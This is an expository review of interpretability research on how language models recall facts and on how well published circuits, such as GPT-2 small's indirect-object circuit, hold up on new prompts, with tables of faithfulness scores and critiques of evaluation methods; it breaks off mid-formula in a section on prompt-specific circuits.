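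The factor *β* corrects for the averaged slopes systematically understating how much *o* changes from one subject to another. The team links this error to the way the model rescales its activations between layers. In four relations they checked, the real change was 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted one. They set *β* to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J, which raised the average match with the model from 43% to 59%. With *β* at 0, the map gives every subject the same answer, yet it still matched the model 17% of the time, presumably because a few answers dominate some relations.

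LRE faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top answer and the model's top answer have the same first token.

The second test, causality, runs the map backwards. Suppose a researcher wants the model to answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. They take *o*′, the final activation for a guitarist such as Cat Stevens, and calculate the change in *s* that should produce it:

Δ*s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*).

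They add Δ*s* to the subject's activation and let the model continue running. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top answer. This test guards against a map that predicts the answer from information the model never uses. An exact inverse of *W* amplifies noise, so they use an approximation that keeps only *W*'s strongest directions.

### Capitals and chief executives

The team picked the relations by hand. They took 20 of the 26 factual relations from CounterFact and the other six from Wikidata, and wrote the non-factual relations themselves. The bias relations cover associations such as the one between occupation and gender. For each relation, they searched for the layer and the approximation of *W* that gave the best causality score, and averaged the results over 24 random draws of the eight examples. They scored only facts that GPT-J got right.

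| Category | Relations | Facts in dataset | Facts GPT-J got right | Relations with LRE faithfulness of at least 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | 7 of 26 |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | 5 of 8 |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | 4 of 6 |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | 6 of 6 (one has no published score) |

Hernandez and colleagues report a robust linear map for 48% of relations, which corresponds to the 22 of 46 in the last column. This figure depends heavily on the mix of relation types, since the share is 27% among factual relations and 75% among the others. It also gives each relation equal weight, regardless of how many facts it contains.

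The factual relations themselves range from near-perfect to near zero:

| Relation | LRE faithfulness | Causality | Correct facts per draw | Distinct answers in dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country's largest city | 0.92 | 0.99 | 16 | 24 |
| Country's capital | 0.88 | 0.99 | 16 | 24 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.94 | 244 | 5 |
| Person's university | 0.64 | 0.91 | 41 | 69 |
| Landmark's country | 0.36 | 0.68 | 565 | 91 |
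| Company's headquarters | 0.21 | 0.49 | 316 | 163 |
| Person's mother | 0.14 | 0.39 | 183 | 962 |
| Person's father | 0.07 | 0.28 | 206 | 968 |
| Company's CEO | 0.06 | 0.31 | 90 | 287 |

If the researchers had studied only capitals, they would have concluded that GPT-J recalls facts by applying one linear step to the subject. The linear map matches the model's answer for nearly nine countries in ten, and edits based on it almost always work. Studying only CEOs would have supported the opposite conclusion equally well. GPT-J names dozens of CEOs correctly, but none of the linear methods the team tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time, at any layer.

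The usual robustness checks would not have exposed either mistake. Four wordings of the capitals prompt gave scores between 0.84 and 0.87, and scores from different draws of the eight examples had a standard deviation of 0.07. Changing the model would not have helped much either, because the ranking of relations in GPT-J correlates at 0.85 with the ranking in GPT-2 XL and at 0.71 with that in LLaMA-13B.

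The correctness filter removes a larger share of prompts from some relations than from others. After the team set aside eight countries as examples, GPT-J correctly named the capitals of all 16 that remained. It named the right mother for fewer than one in five people, so the score for mothers is based on an unusual minority of families.

The filter also lets guesses through. One of the bias relations links names to likely birthplaces, and its map scored 0.92. A linear map can therefore fit a guess based on how a name looks at least as well as it fits a capital city. Such guesses are one of the shortcuts that PrISM screens for.

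The layers at which a map works also depend on the prompt format. For athletes' sports, the map worked well from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. When the team removed the relation's wording, leaving pairs such as "LeBron James basketball", the map kept improving in the later layers. The team suggests that late layers normally discard information about the subject to make room for the next word, which in the shortened prompt is the answer.

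### Why some relations look linear

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the worst results have people or companies as answers. They suggested that a model may be unable to encode such a large range of answers linearly in a single layer. But the number of distinct answers in a dataset is a poor measure of how many possible answers a relation has. For example, the table has only 24 capitals because the dataset has only 24 countries.

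*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) attributes most of the difference to how the model represents the subject. It repeats the LRE measurements on OLMo-3-7B, a more recent model, and finds the same spread, with 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. The paper argues that a relation looks linear when the answer is already prominent among the things the model associates with the subject. Warsaw is prominent for Poland, but an athlete's father usually isn't for the athlete.

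To test this, they built the entity lens. It uses the same kind of Jacobian as an LRE but a prompt that names no relation: "[X] is known for". To examine one country, the researchers compute Jacobians at several other countries and combine them:

lens(*s*) = mean of *J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ).

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the other countries removes what countries have in common, so for Russia the lens ranks "vodka" and "Kremlin" above "Europe". The team then found the rank of the answer the model gives when it is actually asked about the relation. The median rank was about 7 for capitals and about 5,000 for fathers. Across 28 relations whose subjects are named entities, these ranks predicted LRE faithfulness with a rank correlation of 0.74.

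The correlation rose slightly, to 0.78, when the team controlled for how common the answers are and how many subjects share each one. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out one type of subject at a time. However, the method still depends partly on the relation, because the team needs the model's answer to the relation prompt before they can look up that answer's position.

The result is also weaker in other models. The correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 in six of them and was lowest in GPT-J, the model in which Hernandez and colleagues found the pattern. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, a simpler method that converts *s* directly into vocabulary scores predicted faithfulness better.

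The wording of the neutral prompt also matters. In Qwen3 8B, "[X] is known for" gave a correlation of only 0.34. Adding a line break in front raised it to 0.66, and other wordings gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. The team had a technical reason for the line break, since activations at the first position of a text were abnormally large, but they tried these variations after seeing a low correlation.

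#### Few possible answers

Maps for some relations were more faithful than the lens predicted. The gaps for the gender associated with a name and the continent of a landmark were among the largest. Few people would say that a name is "known for" its gender, but a map can do well on weak evidence when there are only two possible answers. Maps for fathers, mothers and CEOs were less faithful than predicted. Those relations have hundreds of answers, and nearly every answer is correct for only one subject.

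Evidence from word embeddings seems to suggest the opposite, but it comes from a test that is easier to pass than an LRE. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that one-to-one relations such as verb inflections are perfectly linear in three models, while one-to-many relations are not. Their test requires a linear rule that separates related pairs from unrelated ones, but the rule doesn't have to work on new pairs. Their derivational relations, such as a verb and the noun formed from it, had 101 to 202 pairs each, and even the smallest embeddings represent a pair with 600 numbers. With so many numbers per pair, a linear rule could probably fit an arbitrary one-to-one pairing of words. The result therefore does little to explain why fathers are harder than capitals.

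#### First tokens

The maps for universities also did better than the lens predicted, but only because many of the answers begin with the same word. OLMo-3-7B's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the relation, and 29 of the 69 universities begin with that word. A map that always outputs "University" agrees with the model on most people without identifying anyone's university. The same problem, which Hernandez and colleagues warn about, probably inflates the 0.64 they report for GPT-J. In GPT-J, only 54% of the university names can be told apart by their first token. The figure for fathers is even lower, at 41%, yet the map still fails there.

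A similar artefact almost changed the result for the entity lens. At first, both relations with years as answers scored 100%. OLMo-3-7B writes the space before a number as a separate token, so the matching predictions from the map and the model were just the space. Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, and the scores fell to 74% and 79%. Without this correction, the main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

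Some subjects are ambiguous too. For Barry Sobel, listed in the dataset as an actor, the lens ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" among its top five words, apparently because the model confused him with the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. A poor score may therefore mean that the prompt led the model to the wrong person.

#### Scores on the fitted facts

The faithfulness scores for OLMo-3-7B are probably too high. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and *β* and chose the best using the same facts they then scored. Those facts include the examples in the prompt and the ones they used to fit the map. The 87.5% score for capitals represents 21 of 24 countries, and 16 of the 24 were either in the prompt or used to fit the map. The team acknowledges that these scores do not show how well the maps work on separate data.

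In another experiment, they collected 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B could name both cities correctly. With a single fixed layer and *β*, the map reproduced only 12 of the 22 capitals. It was right for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 that the team had added, which appear less often in text. Its errors included giving Paris as the capital of Morocco and Geneva as the capital of Switzerland.

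These numbers are small, but the two groups differ only in which countries they contain. The claim that "capitals are linear" may apply mostly to well-known countries.

### What the maps pick out

An LRE has a part that depends on the subject, *βWs*, and a constant, *b*. Using the same 22 countries, Rohweder and colleagues combined the constant from the map for capitals with the subject part from the map for largest cities. The hybrid still gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original, while the constant alone gave none. The constant seems to determine which relation the map computes, while the subject part supplies information about the country that works for either relation. The opposite hybrid gave the correct largest city for 8 countries, compared with 12 for the original map.

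In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested each relation's complete map on the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a personal characteristic were interchangeable, scoring around 0.65 in every combination, whereas maps specific to their relations should have failed. Relations with countries as answers formed another such group. The team concludes that a map extracts a coarse property, such as gender or country, from many kinds of subject.

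This explains why some maps transfer, though the size of the effect depends on the choice of relations. Christ and colleagues built a set of 79 relations that overlap by design. In the original 47, most maps worked best on their own relation, although several mismatched pairs scored above 0.7. Some overlaps are accidental and come from spelling. For example, the map for a word's first letter works on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the plain adjective.

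Unlike Hernandez and colleagues, they measured agreement with the true answer instead of the model's answer and trained most of their maps directly, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. On held-out facts from the 79 relations, a compressed version of the maps averaged 0.42, compared with a baseline of 0.30 for always giving the most common answer.

#### Several routes to one answer

Attention heads show a similar division between subject and relation. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied the open model Pythia-2.8b on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because a transformer's final activation is the sum of its components' outputs, they could calculate how much each head directly adds to the logit of any word. They then split each head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

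Some heads, called subject heads, draw on the subject, "The Colosseum", and raise the scores of related words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads draw on the relation, "country of", and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also raise the scores of words that fit the relation. The right answer scores highest because it is the only word that all of these components raise. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, if the subject heads add 2 to "Italy" and "Rome" and the relation heads add 2 to "Italy" and "Spain", "Italy" gets 4 and the others get 2.

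The subject heads respond even when their information is irrelevant. One of them still promoted "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The two types of heads resemble the two parts of an LRE, with relation heads corresponding to the constant and subject heads to *βWs*. However, nobody has matched the heads to these parts, and the two results come from different models.

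The prompt set and the score determine how much of this a study can detect. If researchers measure only the logit of "Italy" minus the logit of "Spain", the relation heads barely show up in the result because they raise both logits. Chughtai and colleagues criticize the IOI study's use of logit difference for the same reason. The choice of subjects also matters. One of the heads they found extracts basketball but no other sport, so on a prompt set of basketball players it would look like a head that extracts any athlete's sport.

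Their own evidence has limits. They wrote a small dataset by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten predictions. They also found preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two attention heads that carry a country's name to the end of prompts asking for its capital. One head maps countries to capitals by itself, even when it receives only the raw input representation of the country. The other can't do this, but it is active in many different tasks, where it seems to amplify whichever answer is ahead. A study that tested only prompts about capitals could conclude that both heads are part of a mechanism for finding capitals.

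#### Specific and general relations

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, asked whether the outputs of attention heads reveal which relation a model is using. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to tell 16 relations apart. Their prompts were natural sentences with blanks for the model to fill in, rather than templates. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the probes identified the relation between a star and its constellation with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 99%, compared with 40% for "part of".

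Relations with fewer possible answers in Wikidata tended to have more precise probes. More precise probes also relied on fewer heads, so a specific relation such as "constellation" has a signal concentrated in fewer heads than a general one such as "part of". These are correlations across just 16 relations, and Popovič and Färber say they can't separate the possible causes. Precision also rose with the similarity of a relation's example sentences. The concentration is a property of the probe, which may rely on a few heads even if the model uses many.

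Constellations were the easiest relation for these probes, but LREs did only moderately well on them, with a faithfulness of 0.41 in GPT-J. Detecting that a prompt calls for a constellation is a different problem from finding the right one.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study, suggests how a model might combine the two steps. The team trained small transformers on random facts. The learned representation of each subject was approximately a sum of its attributes, and an MLP selected the attribute that matched the relation. The team then froze the MLP and gave the subjects new representations built from new facts. The MLP still selected the right attributes, so it had learned how to select them rather than memorizing the facts.

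If larger models work this way, recall could look linear whenever the relation stays fixed and the attribute is prominent in the sum. But the relations in these experiments are random and statistically alike, so the experiments can't explain why recall of capitals differs from recall of fathers.

### Memory against context, tested on capitals

A fact can be present in the model's representation of a subject without appearing in its answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then left the third statement unfinished. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time, while a linear relational embedding (LRE) applied to the last mention of the subject gave it 54% of the time.

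Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used a single relation, country capitals, to study conflicts between a prompt and what a model has learned. Their prompts stated a false capital and then asked for the real one, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals gave 62,992 prompts, all from the same template. The paper describes capitals as representative of the common facts a model might learn. Capitals also gave clean data, since the models named either the real capital or the false one at least 80% of the time.

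Some of their findings concern behaviour, meaning which city the model names. The Pythia and GPT-2 models relied more on memory when either the country or the false capital was common in the training data. (They had exact training-data counts only for Pythia and used them to approximate those for GPT-2.) Larger models also relied more on memory, up to the largest size tested, 2.8 billion parameters.

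Yu and colleagues calculated how much each attention head favoured the memorized city over the one in the prompt, and found heads that promoted each. When they multiplied the output of one "memory head" in Pythia-1.4b by −0.7, the model gave the city from the prompt 88% of the time and the memorized one 4% of the time. Pushing the model towards the memorized answer was harder. Yu and colleagues say that the mechanism does not necessarily generalize well. They found that the memory head specifically promotes geographic information, which is reason enough to doubt that it would play the same role in recalling the author of a book.

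In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the behavioural experiments on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five relations: athletes' sports, authors of books, company headquarters, company founders and official languages.

| Finding of Yu and colleagues | Concerns | Result in the replication |
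| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger models rely more on memory | Behaviour | Held for all six relations across the 31 models together, but not in every family |
| Models rely more on memory for common countries | Behaviour | Clear in 17 of 31 models, absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B |
| Rescaling one head changes the answer | Components | Not repeated |

The rank correlation between model size and reliance on memory ranged from 0.43 for official languages to 0.81 for book authors and company founders. Within the Pythia family, the correlation was −0.56 for company headquarters. There are at least two possible explanations for why the large Qwen3 models show no frequency effect. They may have seen so much text that they store even rare countries well, or the general word frequencies used in the replication may not match those in Qwen3's training data, which is not public.

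Reliance on memory varied even more between relations. On average, the models gave the memorized answer on 58% of prompts about official languages but only 7% of those about company headquarters or founders.

Part of this gap reflects missing knowledge rather than how models resolve conflicts. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked for each fact without a false statement in front, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled no book authors. These models followed the prompt because they had no memory of the author to conflict with it. A correctness filter would have helped by removing these cases.

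Phrasing had the largest effect. The team kept the false statement and varied only the question. Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital on 0% of prompts in the original question-and-answer format, 71% when the prompt ended "The capital of Poland is", and 95% when it ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 80 percentage points, but the full results include this shift of 95. The test covered only capitals. The GPT-2 models, which the original study included, shifted by only 7 to 16 points, so that study could easily have missed the problem.

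By contrast, the LRE for capitals barely changed with the wording. The capitals prompts had no false statement competing with the memorized fact, and each included several solved examples that made the task clear. A result that holds up under rewording in one setting may therefore still be sensitive to wording in another.

Extra text between the false statement and the question also had unpredictable effects. A 128-token passage about plant cells raised Pythia-2.8b's use of the false capital from 29% to 93%. Text of the same length lowered it by 39 percentage points in one of the Ministral-3 models. But a fluent passage that supported the falsehood made all 31 models more likely to repeat it.

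The replication provides much less evidence about components. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word scores and found that the preference for one city over the other becomes clear only in the second half of the network. This locates the preference by layer but doesn't test any attention head. They cite Li, Chen and Tong (2025), who found that memory heads and context heads can swap roles when the conflict in the prompt changes slightly. It is still unknown whether the memory head in Pythia-1.4b would keep its role if the question began with "Of course".

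## The indirect object circuit on prompts it was not built from

Researchers need to know a component's role before they can test whether it keeps that role when the prompt changes. They know most about the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues assigned a role to each of 26 attention heads. In 2024, one team tested that circuit on new sentence structures, and another searched for the prompts on which it performed worst.

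### The algorithm and its heads

Wang and colleagues describe a three-step algorithm for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

1. Find all the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once, which here is John.
3. Output the remaining name, Mary.

They call John the subject, or S, and label his two mentions S1 and S2. Mary is the indirect object, or IO. Each type of head works at a particular position in the sentence:

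| Type of head | Number | Where it acts | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2 | The word after S1 ("went") | Copies information about S1 to this position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | S2 | Attends to S1 and signals a repeated name |
| Induction | 4 | S2 | Attends to the word after S1 and sends a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last token of the prompt | Attends to S2 and steers the name movers away from S |
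| Name mover | 3 | Last token of the prompt | Attends to IO and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last token of the prompt | Lowers the scores of the names it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last token of the prompt | Takes over if the name movers stop working |

The backup heads came as a surprise. When the team disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

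The heads don't carry out step 2 quite as written. The S-inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid and also which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts, and found that

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal.

Each signal is 1 if it is the original and −1 if it points to the other name. The name signal is 0 if it points to an unrelated name. The position signal counts for more than twice as much as the name signal, although position is not part of the algorithm.

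The circuit includes each head only at the position listed in the table. To test the circuit, the team used mean ablation. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit, and of the circuit's heads at other positions, with an average over prompts that contain three different names. They left the MLPs active.

### Repeating the right name

If both names occur twice, step 2 removes both and leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues had tried such prompts on the full model but not on the circuit. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, took up the question with two variants:

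- DoubleIO mentions the right name once more, in a clause such as "Mary was happy", just before "John gave a drink to".
- TripleIO adds another mention after that one, such as "Mary sat on a bench".

The right answer is still "Mary" in both. Nainani and colleagues argue that on TripleIO the algorithm should output "John", because Mary is now the most frequent name. Their version goes a little beyond the original three steps, which would remove both names, but neither version gives "Mary".

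The team generated 200 prompts for each variant and ran the full model and the unmodified circuit on them. They calculated faithfulness by dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's.

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

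If "Mary" and "John" were the only options, the model's average logit differences would correspond to probabilities of 97%, 89% and 77% for "Mary", and the circuit's to 96%, 94% and 96%. The model's probability falls as the right name is repeated, while the circuit's hardly changes.

Nainani and colleagues got a score of 0.90 on the original prompts, so the rise to 2.59 comes from the change of prompts. A score above 1 wouldn't show this by itself, because Miller and colleagues got a median well above 1 for this circuit on the original prompts when they patched edges instead of whole heads.

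The wording of the extra mention also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues' earlier test put the extra mention in a separate sentence, and the model's logit difference was 1.23. On DoubleIO, another version of the same test that also mentions the right name one extra time, it was 2.12. This gap is as large as the one between DoubleIO and TripleIO.

### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers evaluate it, and named the effect S2 Hacking. On a DoubleIO prompt, it works as follows:

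1. In the full model, the duplicate token and induction heads respond to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John".
2. Some S-inhibition heads pick up both signals. Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, so it steers the name movers away from both. This makes the model less certain.
3. The circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original prompts. Mean ablation therefore wipes out their signal at the second "Mary".
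4. The S-inhibition heads now receive a repetition signal only for "John". They steer the name movers away from "John", and the circuit outputs "Mary".

The circuit never has to determine which of the repeated names to avoid, because the evaluation code uses the researchers' labels of which name is the subject to find S2. This is harmless on the original prompts, where the subject is the only repeated name, but on DoubleIO the labels supply the circuit with the answer.

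To follow the effect through the network, the team calculated a confidence ratio for each head by dividing its attention to the token that favours the right answer by its attention to the token that favours the wrong one. For duplicate token head 3.0, induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-inhibition head 8.6, the ratio was close to 1 in the full model and much higher in the circuit, where it exceeded 2 for head 8.6. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attended much more to S2 even in the full model, which may be why GPT-2 small still usually gets these prompts right.

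Most heads in the circuit attended to the same places as on the original prompts, with attention scores typically within 0.05. Nainani and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads kept their functions, but the evidence is weak because the ablation blocks much of the new information from reaching those heads. In the full model, the attention of the name movers and several other heads shifted more.

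### The same heads with more inputs

The team then looked for circuits that describe the model on the variants. Starting from the original circuit, they restored the paths from other tokens to the duplicate token and previous token heads. For DoubleIO, restoring the paths from the second "Mary" made the circuit match the model most closely. Paths from the first "Mary" made little difference, and paths from other tokens made the match worse. For TripleIO, the circuit also needed paths from the third "Mary".

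They also used path patching to check every head in the model for a direct effect on the output or on the name movers, and found no new heads worth adding.

| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads in circuit | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Edges in circuit | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Edge overlap with original circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.12 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
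| Faithfulness | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, and there is a good case for this because the new sentence structure did not require different heads, though it could have. The added paths also signal that "Mary" is repeated, as the original paths do for "John", and the S-inhibition heads then suppress the repeated name. This lowers the logit difference, as it does in the full model.

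However, the same experiment shows that the published circuit misdescribes the model on these prompts. The model's logit difference fell by 65% from the original prompts to TripleIO, while the circuit's rose slightly. Anyone using the circuit to predict where GPT-2 small becomes less reliable would have missed the decline. The same heads matter on the new prompts, but at different positions.

The overlap figures also look stronger than they are. The search only added edges to the original circuit and removed none, so the 92% is 110 divided by 120. Even if the search had added 100 edges, the overlap would still have been 52%. The head count treats a duplicate token head as the same node whether it acts at the second "Mary" or at S2, although Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by head and position.

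Reusing components is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits for six tasks in five newer models. With one common method, the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, calculated on components instead of edges. Disabling another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as disabling its own circuit. But most of the shared components were MLPs, whereas the IOI circuit consists of attention heads, so the comparison is rough. The IOI study has better evidence for reuse from path patching, which found that the same heads had similar effects.

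It is less clear how the model chooses between two repeated names. Both the model and the new DoubleIO circuit did better when the right name came first, and the overall score averages over the two orders. Head 2.2, a previous token head, attended mostly to whichever name came first, so the team suggests the head influences the choice. Name order matters on the original prompts too. Miller and colleagues found the circuit more faithful when the wrong name came first, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-2's circuits differ between the two orders.

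### Searching for the worst prompts

Nainani and colleagues designed prompts to break the algorithm. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, instead searched ordinary prompts for those on which a circuit and its model disagree most. They tested the IOI circuit and two others:

- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.
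- The docstring circuit, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs, names the next argument in the description of a Python function.

For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 counterfactual prompts to make a million pairs. They ran the full model on the prompt, then ran the circuit on the same prompt with everything outside it patched from the counterfactual. To compare the outputs, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

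KL = Σ *M*(*t*) × log(*M*(*t*) / *C*(*t*)).

*M*(*t*) and *C*(*t*) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token *t*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The value is 0 when the two outputs are identical. A value of 2 means roughly that the circuit gives the model's likely answers about a seventh (*e*⁻²) of the probability that the model gives them.

Any prompt could be paired with any counterfactual, so the two could differ in place and object as well as in names. As a check, the researchers also ran a million pairs matched as in the original datasets. For IOI, the prompts in each of these pairs had the same place and object.

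| Circuit | Pairs | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

On matched IOI pairs, the circuit gives the model's likely answers, on average, a little over half the probability that the model gives them. In the worst case, the circuit's probability is several thousand times lower than the model's. That gap is 15 standard deviations above the mean, so one could not tell from the average that such prompts exist.

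#### What went wrong

In all ten of the worst-matched IOI pairs the paper lists, the model scores the right name higher and the circuit scores the wrong one higher. One of these prompts introduces Stephen and Jacob and ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model scores "Stephen" higher, while the circuit scores "Jacob" much higher. These failures are serious because the circuit's whole purpose is to avoid the repeated name.

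Eight of those ten prompts involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears. The evidence that romance is the cause is weak, since the dataset contains only eight objects. The other two prompts involve a basketball, which also appears in four of the ten worst mixed pairs, the same number as a kiss. But the object clearly makes a difference, and none of the algorithm's three steps involve it.

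The mixed pairs are harder to interpret. In eight of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them", which would be a sensible completion of the counterfactual prompts, such as "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The patched activations may therefore carry over an answer from the counterfactual prompt. The docstring results show this more clearly. Seven of the ten worst pairs used the same counterfactual, a function with an argument called "file", and each time the circuit answered "file" even though the original prompt had no such argument.

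The researchers defend mixing by arguing that the IOI algorithm doesn't use the place or object, so changing them shouldn't matter. Mixing is a fair test of whether the circuit accounts for the model's whole output. But Wang and colleagues scored their circuit only on its preference between two names, and a circuit can score well on that measure while giving too much probability to "them".

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst mixed pairs, its top answer matched the model's. The worst cases were also predictable. A dispute that began in 1694 can end only in 1695 to 1699 if it ends in the same century, while a counterfactual year ending in 01 allows almost any later year.

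#### How far a search can reach

The paper also calculates how many prompts are needed to estimate the upper end of the distribution. A researcher can get an upper bound on the 99th percentile of the KL divergence by taking the 99.5th percentile of the sampled values, which leaves a margin. With 1,049 independent samples, this value is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% probability and a margin of 0.05 percentage points requires 31,236 samples. The million mixed pairs reuse the same prompts, so the researchers conservatively count them as 1,000 independent samples.

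These guarantees don't bound the single worst case or apply to objects missing from the list. The IOI search also seems to have varied the words in the slots more than the sentence structure. The ten worst matched prompts all share one sentence frame, the ten worst mixed prompts share another, and the right name comes first in all twenty. The circuit's failures were found in a narrow set of prompts, so a broader search might find worse ones.

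Wang and colleagues had already run a worst-case search over heads instead of prompts. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the resulting logit differences. The two values stayed close when they removed random heads or all heads of one type, but when they searched for the combinations that produced the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

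### Later tests of the circuit

Researchers have since tested circuits on altered prompts more regularly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) evaluates IOI circuits on prompts with distracting objects and places. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found that circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of task variants.

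Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes on ordinary IOI prompts. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The original circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit's faithfulness was still 0.96, because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts and barely affect the average. As on DoubleIO and TripleIO, the circuit tended to get the answer right where the model did poorly, although these prompts came from the original templates.

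The team then searched for heads the circuit had left out. After they added 63 combinations of head and position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, on a separate set of 26,000 prompts that included 225 errors. The circuit's agreement with the model on prompts the model got right fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

Some of the added heads carry information about the object. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced and replaced the information those heads read from the object with information from the word "snack". The circuit then gave the right name on 107 of them. For 68 of those 107, the correction disappeared when the team held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed. In those cases, the object affected the choice of name through the heads that are supposed to respond to repetition. This supports uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's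 suspicion that the object matters, though it doesn't show which property of a kiss or a necklace is responsible.

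## Circuits traced prompt by prompt and template by template

Wang and colleagues averaged each head's effect over a mixture of 15 templates and both name orders, so their result would not have shown any differences in how GPT-2 small handled the templates. Two studies from 2026 instead found a separate circuit for every prompt, then looked at which prompts had similar circuits.

### From one attention weight to a circuit

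In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) used ACC++, a refined version of their earlier method, attention causal communication. For a single prompt, ACC++ explains why an attention head at one token (the destination) attends to another (the source).

A head gives every available source token a score and turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If *x* is the activation at the destination and *y* the activation at the source, then

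score = Σₖ *σ*ₖ (*u*ₖ · *x*)(*v*ₖ · *y*).

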